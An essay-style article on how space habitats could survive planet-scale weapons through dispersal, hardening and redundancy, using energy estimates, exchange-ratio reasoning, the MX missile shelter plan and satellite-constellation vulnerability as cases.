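# Dispersal, hardening and redundancy of habitats against planet-scale weapons

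## Planet-scale weapons and the argument for living in many places

A planet-scale weapon can kill everyone on a planet, or destroy the planet, in one attack. Nobody has built one, but known physics permits several kinds, and a civilization that could move asteroids or collect a large share of a star's light would already have most of the parts. A civilization can defend against such weapons in two broad ways. It can guard its planet by watching for the weapon and deflecting or destroying it in time, or it can spread over thousands or millions of habitats, which are built or hollowed-out places in space where people or digital minds live. If it spreads out well enough, no single target is worth attacking.

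Living in many places involves three measures that are easily confused. Dispersal means dividing what is valuable among many places far enough apart that one attack cannot hit two of them. Hardening means raising the force needed to destroy a given place by burying, shielding or strengthening it. Redundancy means having enough spare copies of every vital function that the civilization survives the loss of some. A civilization can have one of these without the others. For example, ten thousand scattered habitats that all depend on a single chip factory have dispersal but lack redundancy.

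### The weapons

Of the planet-scale weapons, a redirected asteroid is the closest to present technology. An attacker would push a large enough rock onto a collision course with the target planet. The push can be small if it comes early, since changing the rock's speed by 20 centimetres a second shifts its position by about the radius of the Earth over a year. In 2022 NASA tested the same technique for protecting the Earth by crashing its DART spacecraft into a small asteroid, which changed the asteroid's orbit. *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, explains why the weapon is a poor one. Even at 240,000 miles an hour, the speed of the very fast asteroid 2021 PH27, a rock would need more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. The defender can use that time to push the rock away, and making it miss is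 easier than steering it to one small patch of space.

A relativistic projectile is a solid object launched at a large fraction of the speed of light. It destroys its target with its kinetic energy, which is (γ − 1)mc², where m is the projectile's mass, v its speed, c the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 90 percent of light speed, γ is about 2.3, so each kilogram carries about 1.2×10^17 joules, or 28 megatons of TNT. The largest nuclear weapon ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba, yielded 50 megatons. Defenders get little warning because the projectile arrives soon after the light from its launch. Fired from ten light-years away at 90 percent of light speed, it arrives about thirteen months after a defender could first see the launch; at 99 percent, the interval is five weeks. It can also carry sensors and small thrusters to correct its aim on the way. However, the attacker has to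 supply all of the energy and cannot recover the projectile.

A beam weapon fires a laser or similar beam that travels at the speed of light, so no warning can arrive before it does. The beam cannot change course after firing. All beams spread as they travel, but a wider transmitter reduces the spread. A transmitter about 20 kilometres wide could keep an infrared beam within an Earth-sized spot at a distance of ten light-years. A Founders Pledge report rates beams well above asteroids as weapons for an advanced civilization, because the owner can fire them repeatedly, adjust their strength and pass off the equipment as a power supply. The report also calls them impossible to evade. This is true for planets, whose positions can be computed far ahead, but may not hold for targets that can use engines to change course.

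### Levels of harm

"Destroying a planet" can mean three things, and the energies they require differ enormously.

The least demanding goal is to kill the inhabitants. The usual yardstick is the Chicxulub impact, which ended the age of the dinosaurs and killed about three quarters of all species. It released roughly 100 million megatons, or 4×10^23 joules. A repeat might not kill every human, so this figure is the low end of the range. Some published figures understate the size of asteroid required. A table in the Founders Pledge report, condensed from the political scientist Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* (2020), gives 8 million megatons for an asteroid 300 to 500 metres across, which is about a thousand times too high. A 500-metre rock of ordinary density, moving at 20 kilometres a second, carries about 9,000 megatons, less than the 13,000 the same table gives for all nuclear weapons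 since 1945. The table's figure for Chicxulub is sound. To kill a planet's inhabitants, an attacker therefore needs a body several kilometres wide, and astronomers already track nearly all of those that come near the Earth.

Wrecking the surface takes more energy, because it means making the planet useless to later settlers as well. One plausible threshold is the energy needed to evaporate the oceans, about 4×10^27 joules, or nine thousand times the energy of the Chicxulub impact.

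Breaking Earth apart means overcoming its gravitational binding energy, the energy needed to pull all of its matter far apart. For a uniform sphere of mass M and radius R, this is 3GM²/5R, where G is the gravitational constant. For Earth, the formula gives 2.2×10^32 joules, about half a billion times the energy of the Chicxulub impact. The true figure is slightly higher because Earth has a dense core.

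The table converts each level into the mass of a projectile and the firing time of a beam that carries the sun's entire output. The entries are minimums, calculated as if every joule does damage.

| Level of harm | Energy (joules) | Projectile at 90% of light speed | Beam with the sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing the inhabitants (Chicxulub as yardstick) | 4×10^23 | 3,600 tonnes | a thousandth of a second |
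| Wrecking the surface (oceans evaporated) | 4×10^27 | 30 million tonnes | 10 seconds |
| Breaking the Earth apart | 2×10^32 | 2 trillion tonnes | about a week |

An attacker who only wants to kill the population has no reason to inflict the damage in the bottom row unless people have dug in deeply enough to survive the damage in the rows above.

### Places to live

The planet surface is the default. Air, gravity and shielding come free there, and everyone shares one address.

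People in a buried settlement live inside a moon, a planet or an asteroid. The American engineer Dandridge Cole proposed an artificial version around 1960. Colin Keay, in *Future Of The Human Race*, a newspaper article of November 1961, described it as an object resembling a small asteroid, about 20 miles long and 10 across, with 50,000 to 100,000 people living on the inside of a thick shell of bonded rock. The shell was meant to stop meteors and cosmic rays. Cole called such a colony "macro-life" because it would grow and reproduce by building copies of itself.

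A fixed-orbit habitat is a built structure that stays on a predictable path. In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), the Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed pairs of rotating cylinders, each about four miles in diameter and 16 miles long. A 1975 NASA summer study worked out a smaller design in more detail, a wheel-shaped tube for 10,000 people at L5, a point that keeps its position relative to the Earth and the moon. The structure would weigh 150,000 tonnes, and its radiation shield, at 4.5 tonnes per square metre, would weigh 9.9 million tonnes. The study group also considered dividing the colony among 25 pairs of small spheres, which would have halved the structural mass, but rejected the idea mainly because the interiors would feel cramped.

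In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the British physicist J. D. Bernal described a space habitat that could change its orbit. The hollow globe, ten miles across and home to perhaps twenty or thirty thousand people, would circle the sun without using fuel and carry a small rocket motor for occasional shifts. An observatory would watch for large meteorites, and the crew would either steer clear of them or knock them aside with fast projectiles. Bernal was thinking of natural hazards, but people in a habitat under attack would want the same two abilities.

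### Where the idea came from

Governments have already tried dispersal on Earth. The historian Peter Galison, in *War against the Center*, describes how Allied planners in the Second World War looked for the few factories whose loss would stop the German economy. They chose ball bearings because one complex at Schweinfurt accounted for 52 percent of German production. On 14 October 1943, more than two hundred bombers dropped 450 tons of bombs on the plant and destroyed a tenth of its machinery. The Germans then began moving the plant, and half of it was elsewhere by the time the Allies sent eight hundred planes in August 1944. They also split aircraft production among hundreds of sites, many of them in forest clearings, and output rose during 1944. Power stations could not be dispersed in this way, and the American survey of the bombing concluded that the Allies should have hit them.

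The same survey team then went to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and afterward recommended that American cities spread out. In August 1951, two years after the first Soviet atomic test, President Truman announced a national policy of industrial dispersion. *Military Technology and the Survival of Cities*, a Cold War study for the US Defense Department, later compared the costs and benefits of hardening, dispersal, active defenses and combinations of these.

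The argument for living in many places developed separately in writing about space. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory, wrote in a 1911 letter quoted by ESA (2003) that humanity could not stay in its cradle forever. His remark was about humanity growing up and mentioned no enemy. Accounts of the survival argument often start with the political scientist Louis Halle, who argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1980 that space colonies would preserve humanity through a nuclear war. Dandridge Cole had made a survival argument nearly twenty years earlier. In January 1961, TIME's *Science* pages reported that he had told the American Astronautical Society that humanity's best hope was to leave the Earth, and Centauri Dreams' *Remembering Dandridge Cole* (2012) names the spread of weapons among his main worries. The earliest description of asteroid bombardment that Founders Pledge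 could find is also Cole's, in *Islands in Space*, which he published with Donald Cox in 1964.

O'Neill argued for space settlement mostly on the grounds of energy, pollution and living space. He wrote that he hoped for fewer territorial wars but hesitated to promise an end to them. In a 1970s recording that 99% Invisible rebroadcast, he also tied space settlement to the survival of the human race. His followers in the L5 Society, which campaigned for space colonies, feared nuclear war as well as scarcity. According to a historian quoted in The Space Review, their circle also helped bring about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defense program of the 1980s.

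A contributor to Prospect's *Will humans colonise space?* (2001) put the case for living in many places with a proverb about eggs and baskets. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, a critical essay, cites Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the former NASA administrator Michael Griffin for later versions. Nearly all of these writers had in mind a disaster on Earth, such as an asteroid strike or a nuclear war between earthly powers, that would leave a colony elsewhere unharmed. An enemy with a planet-scale weapon might seek out the colony afterwards, so the argument for dispersal has to be correspondingly stronger.

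### The argument in six premises

Strategists call conditions offense-dominant when attacking is cheaper than defending, and defense-dominant when the reverse is true. Which term applies depends on both the weapon and the target. Bombers that could damage Schweinfurt achieved much less against workshops scattered through the woods. If destroying a habitat costs three times as much as replacing it, conditions are defense-dominant, but an attacker with ten times the defender's wealth may still win.

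The argument for dispersal is that it shifts the advantage from offense to defense. The modest conclusion is that the civilization survives the weapon, and the ambitious one is that nobody has a reason to fire it. The ambitious conclusion rests on six premises.

1. *A planet-scale weapon destroys only what is gathered in one place.* Energy thins out as it spreads. The sun's entire output, distributed evenly over a disc as wide as the Earth's orbit, comes to only four times the strength of ordinary sunlight at the Earth.

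2. *A dispersed civilization offers no such place.* This covers more than population. There must be no capital, factory or archive on which everyone else depends, and nothing like the German power stations.

3. *Hunting habitats singly costs the attacker more than it costs the defender.* The measure is the exchange ratio: what the attacker spends to destroy one unit, divided by what the defender spends to provide or replace it. The premise puts that ratio above one, with the cost of finding each habitat included.

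4. *Losses are independent, so a viable remainder survives.* Suppose an attack gives each of 10,000 habitats a 99 percent chance of destruction, separately. On average a hundred survive, and the chance that none does is less than one in 10^43. If a single flaw can kill all of them together, which engineers call a common-cause failure, the number of habitats gives no such assurance. "Viable" adds a further condition, that the survivors have the people, machines and knowledge to rebuild.

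5. *An attacker who cannot finish gains nothing worth the cost.* Here the argument passes from surviving the weapon to making it pointless, and so from physics to motives. An attacker might want territory, or safety from a rival, or simply the rival's death, and a surviving remainder frustrates these aims to different degrees. It may also strike back.

6. *The price of living this way is bearable and does not create new attackers.* NASA's wheel would need about a thousand tonnes of structure and shielding for each inhabitant, before anyone counts what people lose by giving up large cities. The clause about attackers answers a worry as old as the designs: Bernal himself expected his globes to grow apart and to compete for sunlight and raw material.

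## Dispersal: what dividing the target does to the attacker's costs

Dispersal depends on how many places there are and how far apart they lie. The distance has to exceed the reach of the weapon, so a spacing that works against one weapon may fail against a larger one. Soule and Davison (1979), in *The MX Missile and Multiple Protective Structure Basing*, a study for the US Congress, assumed that missile shelters in the desert had to be 7,000 feet (about two kilometres) apart so that one large Soviet warhead could not destroy two of them. Against smaller warheads, 4,000 feet would be enough. Habitats in space could be much farther apart. A billion of them spread evenly through a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit would lie about 240,000 kilometres apart, more than half the distance from the Earth to the moon.

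Dispersal alone does not provide redundancy, since even a billion habitats may depend on the same few chip factories. Decoys add false targets that an attacker must hit, but no places to live. The Pentagon also distinguishes between these ideas. The terms it adopted in 2015 for making satellites resilient, listed in The Space Review, include "proliferation" (more satellites of the same type), "distribution" (many satellites sharing one job) and "deception".

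Premise 2, that a dispersed civilization has no place where everything is gathered, can fail even if there is no vital factory or capital. City sizes on Earth roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest city has about half the population of the largest, the third-largest has a third, and so on. If the sizes of a billion habitats followed the same rule, the largest 24,000 or so would hold half of the people. An attacker could then kill half the civilization with about 24,000 successful hits, rather than the half billion needed if all habitats were the same size. The premise therefore requires many habitats of similar size.

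### A billion small targets

The researcher Beren Millidge has proposed an extreme form of dispersal. According to an anonymous physics review of his essay, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, people would live in billions of small habitats on randomized orbits, each worth little as a target.

Suppose an attacker throws a one-kilogram projectile at each of a billion such habitats. At a tenth of the speed of light (γ ≈ 1.005), each projectile carries 4.5×10^14 joules of kinetic energy, or roughly 100 kilotons of TNT. If one hit destroys one habitat, the campaign takes 4.5×10^23 joules. That is about the energy of the Chicxulub impact, and about one 500-millionth of the energy needed to break the Earth apart.

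Whether one hit is enough depends on the habitat. A one-kilogram iron ball crossing the radiation shield of NASA's wheel for 10,000 people would run into about 14 times its own mass of rock, so it would release most of its energy there. That is about three million joules for each kilogram of the wheel's 150,000-tonne structure, roughly three times what it takes to melt aluminium. The energy would not spread evenly, but the wheel would be unlikely to survive. Cole's 20-mile shell of bonded rock would probably survive. In the 1962 Sedan test, the United States buried a 104-kiloton bomb, with almost the same energy as one hit, in the Nevada desert, and it dug a crater about 390 metres wide and 100 metres deep. Even if destroying each habitat took a thousand hits, the attacker would need only about as much energy as the sun gives off in 1.2 seconds.

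Dispersal makes a single large weapon wasteful, because a projectile big enough to kill a planet's population can hit only one habitat. But the attacker can divide the same energy among many smaller projectiles. The energy needed to break the Earth apart would be enough to launch a one-kilogram projectile at each of 5×10^17 habitats.

Dispersal multiplies the work of finding, tracking and hitting targets. An attacker who fired one perfectly aimed shot every second would need 32 years to destroy a billion habitats. A civilization that built new habitats at 3 percent a year would add 30 million in the first year, nearly as many as the attacker destroyed. With a thousand launchers firing at the same rate, the attacker would finish in 12 days and construction would make no difference. The outcome therefore depends on each side's speed as well as its costs.

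### The exchange ratio

Premise 3 depends on the exchange ratio, R, which can be written as

R = (F + S/p) / H

where F is what the attacker spends on finding and following one habitat, S is the price of one shot, p is the chance that a shot destroys its target, and H is the price of providing or replacing the habitat. Dividing S by p gives the average cost of firing until a shot succeeds, provided the attacker can see the result of each one. The premise holds when R is above one.

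It fails by a wide margin for NASA's wheel if we count only energy. The designers planned to take most of the material from the moon. Lifting ten million tonnes off the moon takes at least 2.8×10^16 joules, about 60 times the energy of the projectile that would destroy the finished habitat. If finding the wheel takes no energy and every shot hits, R is about 0.016.

Assuming a perfectly efficient launcher that never misses gives the worst case for the defender, and either assumption could be far off. A launcher that turned only 1 percent of its energy into the motion of the projectile would bring R to about 1.6, as would a perfectly efficient launcher that hit once in a hundred shots. Habitats that changed course at random could force many misses. Energy is also only a rough measure of cost. Nobody knows what it would cost to build a launcher that can reach a tenth of light speed, or a telescope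 network that can follow a billion moving objects, and these could easily cost more than the energy. Still, the calculation shows that the defender cannot rely on the number of habitats alone, and that any advantage has to come from making them cheap, or hard to find and hit.

H also leaves out the people inside. A defender can replace a structure but not its inhabitants, so a civilization might suffer terribly even if the exchange ratio is in its favor.

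Decoys change the ratio in a way that is easy to calculate. If the defender adds d decoys for every habitat, each at a price c, and the attacker cannot tell them apart, then

R = (1 + d)(F + S/p) / (H + dc)

Each extra decoy raises R as long as a decoy costs less than a habitat, but R always stays below (F + S/p)/c, the attacker's cost for one target divided by the cost of a decoy. Decoys can therefore bring R above one only if a decoy costs less than the attacker spends on one target. For NASA's wheel in the worst case, with each decoy costing a hundredth as much as a habitat, the defender would need about 170 decoys per habitat to bring R above one. Together, those decoys would cost 1.7 times as much as the habitat they protected.

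A convincing decoy may not be cheap. Heat is fairly easy to match, because a habitat that runs on sunlight gives off about as much heat as an empty balloon of the same size and color. Weight is harder to fake. The slight pressure of sunlight barely moves a habitat of ten million tonnes, but it would push a hollow balloon made of film weighing ten grams per square metre some 400 kilometres off the habitat's path in a day. An attacker with good telescopes could therefore tell them apart by their drift. The defender could fill the balloon with rock or fit it with thrusters, but either change would bring its price closer to a habitat's.

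### Weapons that cover an area

Instead of aiming at each habitat, an attacker might release enough energy to kill everything within reach. Premise 1 holds up well in this case. Vaporizing the rock shield of NASA's wheel would take about 4.5×10^10 joules per square metre. To deliver that much at the distance of the Earth's orbit, an explosion at the center of the swarm would need about 10^34 joules, which is roughly the sun's output in a year and 28 billion times the energy of the aimed hits. Much lighter damage might kill the inhabitants, but even if a millionth of that dose were enough, the explosion would take 28,000 times as much energy as hitting the habitats separately.

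The best size for a weapon is also different in space. In air, blast radius grows with the cube root of a bomb's energy, so ten bombs of a tenth the size wreck about twice the area of one large bomb. A vacuum carries no blast wave, and the radius at which radiation does a given amount of damage grows with the square root of the energy. An explosion a hundred times stronger therefore reaches ten times as far and covers a thousand times the volume. An attacker who relied on area effects against a swarm would prefer one large explosion to many small ones, but one who could aim at individual habitats would divide the energy.

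A distant beam falls between the two. The 20-kilometre transmitter described earlier can keep its beam within an Earth-sized spot at ten light-years, but a habitat two kilometres wide would intercept only one part in 40 million of that beam. Delivering 4.5×10^14 joules to each of a billion habitats would take the sun's whole output for about 13 hours, compared with a thousandth of a second to kill the inhabitants of one planet. Dispersal therefore greatly increases the energy the attacker needs, although the attacker could reduce it by building a wider transmitter.

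### Two hundred missiles in 4,600 shelters

The United States nearly tested these ideas at great expense. In the late 1970s, officials expected that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy more than 90 percent of America's land-based nuclear missiles in a surprise attack, because its warheads had become accurate enough to hit fixed silos. The Air Force was developing the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. In September 1979 President Carter decided to hide 200 of the missiles among 4,600 concrete shelters, preferably in Nevada and Utah.

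Medalia (1981), in *Assessing the Options for Preserving ICBM Survivability*, compared the plan to a shell game. Each missile would have its own cluster of 23 shelters. About every six months, a huge transporter would visit all 23, leaving the missile in one and pretending to leave it in the others. Those shelters would hold simulators, steel and concrete arches of about 230 tonnes that imitated the missile's weight and other detectable properties. Arms-control treaties required each side to be able to count the other's missiles, so the shelters would have doors that crews could open to let Soviet satellites see inside. The Soviets would know that each cluster held one missile but not which shelter it was in.

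The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) stated the aim of making the Soviets use more warheads in an attack than they destroyed. At the time, by Medalia's figures, 1,052 Soviet warheads could destroy most of the 2,152 warheads on American land-based missiles. With the shelters in place, the Soviets would have to fire at least 5,452 warheads to attack 3,552 American ones.

The plan worked only with enough shelters. Air Force planners expected the Soviets to have about 2,700 warheads available to attack the shelters. The table shows how many missiles would survive if the attacker spread its warheads evenly, with no more than two per shelter, and each warhead had an 85 percent chance of destroying its shelter. The figures for larger Soviet forces are estimates for 1990 and 1995 without a treaty limit, made by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment and quoted by Medalia.

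| Shelters | Missiles | Soviet warheads | Missiles expected to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,700 | 2 |
| 4,600 | 200 | 2,700 | 100 |
| 4,600 | 200 | 7,000 | 17 |
| 8,250 | 360 | 7,000 | 100 |
| 12,500 | 550 | 12,000 | 101 |

The top row is a reduced version that the Reagan administration considered in 1981. It would have cost $28.7 billion, or about $14 billion for each surviving missile, because the Soviets had enough warheads to hit every shelter twice. The full system would have cost $40.7 billion and saved fifty times as many missiles. Adding habitats likewise helps much more once they outnumber the attacker's shots. If an attacker has two good shots for every habitat, doubling the number of habitats still leaves one shot for each, so the next doubling helps much more.

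The Soviets could respond by building more missiles or by putting more, smaller warheads on the ones they had. Their largest missile, the SS-18, had flown with up to ten warheads, but Soule and Davison report an estimate that it could carry about 25 smaller ones. Doing this across the Soviet force would raise the number of warheads on the same 820 missiles from 5,928 to about 15,000. Each small warhead would still have a better than 90 percent chance of destroying a shelter, if Soviet accuracy improved as expected. Dividing a payload helps the attacker until the warheads become too weak to destroy their targets, and the shelters were soft enough that the Soviets were far from that limit.

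Soule and Davison's cost figures nevertheless favored the defender. A large warhead on a new missile would cost the Soviets up to $8 million, while the United States could offset it with about $3 million of extra shelters and missiles, an exchange ratio of up to 2.7. Splitting existing payloads into smaller warheads would be cheaper for the Soviets, but it would let the Americans build shelters closer together, cutting the cost of the response to $1.4–1.8 million per warhead. Soule and Davison concluded that Soviet costs would be similar to American costs or higher in both cases.

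President Reagan (1981) disagreed when he cancelled the shelters on 2 October. However many shelters the United States built, he said, "the Soviets can build more missiles, more quickly, and just as cheaply." His claim about price seems inconsistent with Soule and Davison's figures, except perhaps for split payloads, though their figure for large Soviet warheads rested on an American estimate from 1974. His claim about speed was stronger. The Soviets were already deploying about 125 new missiles a year, which could carry 750 to 1,250 warheads. The Americans planned to build shelters at a similar rate, but construction would not start until 1984. The Office of Technology Assessment warned that the United States would have to predict the size of the Soviet force several years ahead, and GAO, the congressional audit agency, said that nobody could yet predict the final number of shelters or their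 cost.

Another weakness was that the plan depended on secrecy. A missile in a shelter gives off heat, sound, magnetic and radio signals, and traces of chemicals and radiation. If the Soviets learned to detect any one of these and the simulators failed to copy it, they could attack 200 shelters and ignore the other 4,400. The Office of Technology Assessment called concealment "the equivalent of a new technology". Supporters replied that the Soviets could never be sure they had found every missile, and would be risking their country's survival if they attacked. That argument has some force if the attacker fears retaliation, but much less if it expects none.

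An attacker also needs fewer warheads if it can tell which of its missiles have failed. Soule and Davison examined a slightly larger system, with 310 missiles in 5,500 shelters, that would save about 1,000 American warheads from the expected attack. To reduce that number below 150, the Soviets would need about 6,500 extra warheads if they had to fire twice at every shelter, but only 2,000 if they could see which missiles had failed and replace only those. A telescope that can confirm whether a habitat has been destroyed could likewise save an attacker more than it costs.

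The defender could also have used secrecy to make interceptors more effective, by defending only the shelter that held the missile and leaving the other 22 undefended. If the interceptor works, the Soviets must send a second warhead to each of the 23 shelters, because they do not know which one is defended. Soule and Davison give an example in which two interceptors, each with an even chance of success, offset 20 extra Soviet warheads. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited such a system, and it would have been useless if the Soviets had found the missiles.

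Politics also mattered. In May 1981 the Mormon Church, to which more than 70 percent of Utah's people belonged, objected to the strain on the region's water, communities and environment, and to the fallout that an attack would spread. Reagan put the MX in existing silos while the government looked for something better, but denied that domestic opposition had influenced him. Critics said these silos would be the most attractive targets in the American arsenal, because every one would hold a missile, with no decoys (Medalia, *MX Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Program*, 1981). The plan for 200 hidden missiles eventually shrank to a program for 50 in vulnerable silos (Zwart, 2012).

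The comparison with habitats has limits. Nearly all the shelters would have been empty, whereas habitats have other uses that may offset part of the cost of dispersal. Planners also counted the loss of half the missiles as a success, but no government would regard the death of half its population that way. Soule and Davison doubted that an unfavorable cost ratio would stop a determined opponent, noting that the Soviets had probably spent more on air defenses than the Americans had on getting their bombers through them.

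### Satellite constellations

Satellites are the closest existing case to a swarm of habitats. For decades, most satellite services depended on a few large, expensive satellites. The strategist Colin Gray, quoted in The Space Review, listed the scarcity of valuable targets among the reasons offense may seem stronger in space. Companies and armed forces now put thousands of small satellites in low orbit. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain*, a commentary on SpaceX's internet satellites, argues that such constellations are shifting the balance decisively toward defense. When a constellation has several thousand satellites, each one an attacker shoots down barely reduces the service.

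This reasoning applies to weapons that destroy satellites one at a time. Garretson (2026), in *Resilience from Above*, agrees that large constellations offer some protection against ground-launched missiles and hostile satellites, but argues that they offer none against a nuclear explosion in orbit. Nearly every satellite in low orbit could fail within a week, and a single explosion might destroy everything there within a month. The drifting wrecks could begin to collide within days.

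A nuclear explosion can do this because the Earth's magnetic field traps electrons from it in belts around the planet, so its energy does not simply thin out with distance. Satellites in low orbit pass through these belts many times a day and absorb a little more radiation each time. The United States demonstrated the trapping in 1958 with the small explosions of Operation Argus. The danger to satellites became clear in July 1962, when the American Starfish Prime test, a 1.4-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up, ruined several of the few satellites then in orbit. Premise 1 fails in these conditions because the satellites, though they may be hundreds of kilometres apart, all move through the same trapped radiation.

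The exchange ratio therefore falls sharply. An attacker needs one fission bomb and a medium-sized missile or small rocket. Garretson estimates that even a minimal replacement of the American military satellites in low orbit would cost tens of billions of dollars. If the bomb and rocket cost $1 billion and the replacements $20 billion, the ratio is 0.05, before counting commercial satellites. Money alone would not restore service quickly, because the radiation could disable new satellites for about a year and a half. Experimental methods of draining the radiation belts might shorten this period to several months.

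Garretson, a retired US Air Force officer, wants the United States to build factories on the moon and use asteroid material, so that it could replace satellites without launching them from Earth. An enemy would then have to attack the factories too, and striking them first would give warning of the main attack. He thinks the country could be ready to soften the effects of an explosion within a decade. But the industry does not exist yet, and he says NASA spends less than 2 percent of its moon program's annual budget on using space resources.

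Distance is a simpler protection. Satellites at the altitude of the Global Positioning System lie well above the radiation belts that a low explosion would fill, although they need bigger rockets to get there and bigger antennas to do the same work. A few satellites at different altitudes may therefore survive an attack that disables thousands in low orbit. Habitats crowded into low orbit around a planet with a strong magnetic field would face a similar danger. Thick shields could protect the people inside, but not the solar panels and antennas outside. If the habitats circled the sun instead, far from any such field, the attacker would have to find and attack them one at a time.

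## Mobility and concealment: how hard a moving habitat is to hit

An attacker who has to hit habitats one at a time must know where each will be when the weapon arrives. Planets move predictably, but a habitat with engines can change course at random and try to hide. In the exchange ratio, moving lowers p, the chance that a shot succeeds, and hiding raises F, the cost of finding the target.

### Targeting lag

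The targeting lag is the age of the attacker's information when the weapon arrives. Suppose the attacker lives near the closest star to the sun, 4.2 light-years away. Light from the habitat takes 4.2 years to reach the attacker's telescope. If the attacker fires a laser immediately, the beam takes another 4.2 years to cross the same distance, so the information used to aim it is 8.4 years old when it arrives. The lag for a beam is therefore twice the distance in light-time, and a better telescope or laser cannot shorten it.

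Suppose the habitat changed its speed by 10 metres a second, a sprinter's pace, just after that light left. Over 8.4 years it would drift about 2.65 million kilometres from its predicted position, nearly seven times the distance to the moon. The attacker does not know the direction of the change, so the habitat could be anywhere in a sphere of that radius. A beam passes through the whole depth of the sphere, so the attacker only has to cover the disc it sees. If the habitat is one kilometre in radius, that disc has about 7×10^12 (2.65 million squared) times the area of the habitat's cross-section.

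That figure is for a habitat drifting through empty space. One orbiting the sun at the Earth's distance can reach fewer positions, because only changes of speed along the orbit build up over time. After 8.4 years, its possible positions fill a strip some 16 million kilometres long but only 50,000 kilometres wide, seen from above the orbit. The strip holds about 200 billion spots, a thirty-fifth as many as in empty space, though the habitat can widen it somewhat by firing its engines more than once.

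The attacker can also light the whole disc of positions the habitat could occupy, instead of aiming at one point. *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016), a study of lasers for deflecting asteroids, estimates that boiling away rock at a useful rate takes more than 10 million watts per square metre. The table applies that threshold at four distances for a habitat in open space that changes its speed by 10 metres a second.

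| Attacker's distance | Targeting lag of a beam | Drift | Possible spots | Power to burn them all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth to sun | 17 minutes | 10 km | 100 | 3×10^15 watts |
| Neptune to sun | 8.3 hours | 300 km | 90,000 | 3×10^18 watts |
| Nearest star | 8.4 years | 2.65 million km | 7×10^12 | 2×10^26 watts |
| Andromeda galaxy | 5 million years | 1.6 trillion km | 2.5×10^24 | 8×10^37 watts |

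Within the solar system, dodging gives little protection and takes a great deal of fuel. If each shot covers one spot, having a hundred spots where NASA's wheel could be brings its exchange ratio to the 1.6 calculated earlier, but that ratio leaves out the fuel. To gain 10 metres a second in 17 minutes, the ten-million-tonne wheel would need the thrust of about three Saturn V moon rockets. It would have to repeat this every 17 minutes, because in that time the attacker could see the new course and fire at it. Over a year the changes would add up to 316 kilometres a second, far beyond any rocket. Against an attacker at the nearest star, one change every 8.4 years is enough.

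Lasers already proposed would be dangerous at the shorter range. Hibberd (2024), in *Minimum Safe Distances for DE-STAR Space Lasers*, considers an array ten kilometres square, with a beam of tens of gigawatts, meant for deflecting asteroids and pushing spacecraft. It could boil rock in a patch about 30 metres wide from as far away as the Earth is from the sun. It could not cover a disc 20 kilometres wide, so a habitat that kept dodging would be fairly safe, at least until it ran out of fuel.

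Hibberd is concerned that the owner might turn the array on the Earth, and one remedy he discusses is to put it too far away to do harm. *Graphene Sails with Phased Array Optical Drive* (2015), which proposes a similar laser for interstellar probes and remarks that it "would make a fine weapon system", suggests a site beyond the Earth's orbit for the same reason. This remedy suits a civilization on one planet, but if people live in habitats all around the sun, any site for the laser will be close to some of them.

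### Beams that do not need to be aimed

The third row of the table is bad for the defender. The sun gives off about 4×10^26 watts, so an attacker with the whole output of a similar star could burn the entire disc using half of it, without knowing where in the disc the habitat was. A velocity change of 10 metres a second would therefore not save the habitat. At the threshold intensity, vaporizing the rock shield of NASA's wheel would take about 75 minutes.

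Unpredictable movement forces an attacker to use 10^30 joules to kill the 10,000 people in one habitat, over two million times the energy of the Chicxulub impact. But destroying a billion habitats would take far less than a billion times as much energy. If they are all within the Earth's distance of the sun, the discs of their possible positions overlap, and the attacker can sweep the whole region once with about 3×10^33 joules, or three months of the star's output. This limits the protection that unpredictable movement can provide, and the defender can raise the limit only by spreading the habitats over a larger area. A swarm that extended to Neptune's orbit would cover 900 times the area, and sweeping it would take about 240 years of the star's output.

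Anders Sandberg, who studies the physical limits of future technology, described the same problem in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He had calculated that a Dyson sphere, a swarm of collectors that captures a star's whole output, could boil away planets many light-years off if lasers covered its surface. But its owner would see a maneuvering spacecraft only where it had been years earlier, and would not know where to aim. Sandberg said that if the owner spread the light over the whole planetary system instead, the inhabitants would see only a bright new star.

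Whether he is right depends on how far the inhabitants have spread. Spread over a disc that reaches Neptune's orbit, the star's output is less than half a percent as intense as sunlight at Earth, which is harmless. Over a disc that reaches only Earth's orbit, it is four times as intense as sunlight at Earth. A dark sphere left in light about three times as strong as ours will eventually reach the boiling point of water, so the attacker could overheat every unprotected habitat in the inner system within days or weeks. A mirrored sunshade would reflect most of the light, so the method works only on people who have not prepared for it.

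Sandberg sees a general trade-off between information and energy. An attacker with only a rough idea of where a target is has to destroy the whole area around it, which takes more energy than firing a laser at a precisely known location.

### Distance, crowding and warning

More broadly, Sandberg thinks distance protects people as long as they can move. A missile fired at somebody on Mars takes months to arrive, and the target can use that time to leave. In Earth orbit, everything is close together and moving fast, so lasers, missiles and debris are all serious dangers. He gives the example of a habitat that escapes a fast asteroid by drifting 100 metres from its expected position. A habitat two kilometres wide would have to move farther.

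He thinks war may get harder as people first spread through space, then easier within each planetary system as they learn to travel quickly, and harder again across a galaxy, so safety would not simply increase with distance. He called the matter "very unclear". The table partly supports his view, since a civilization able to build very powerful lasers could easily reach everything in its own planetary system.

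A habitat that constantly changes course at random can evade weapons moving at or near the speed of light, even though they give no warning. The shot arrives where the habitat would have been if it had not changed course. A habitat that waited to see the shot before moving would be too late, because the first light of the attack arrives together with the attack. People would therefore have to live in moving habitats during peacetime too. They could not settle in a few crowded places and scatter when war threatened, because the beam might be the first sign of war.

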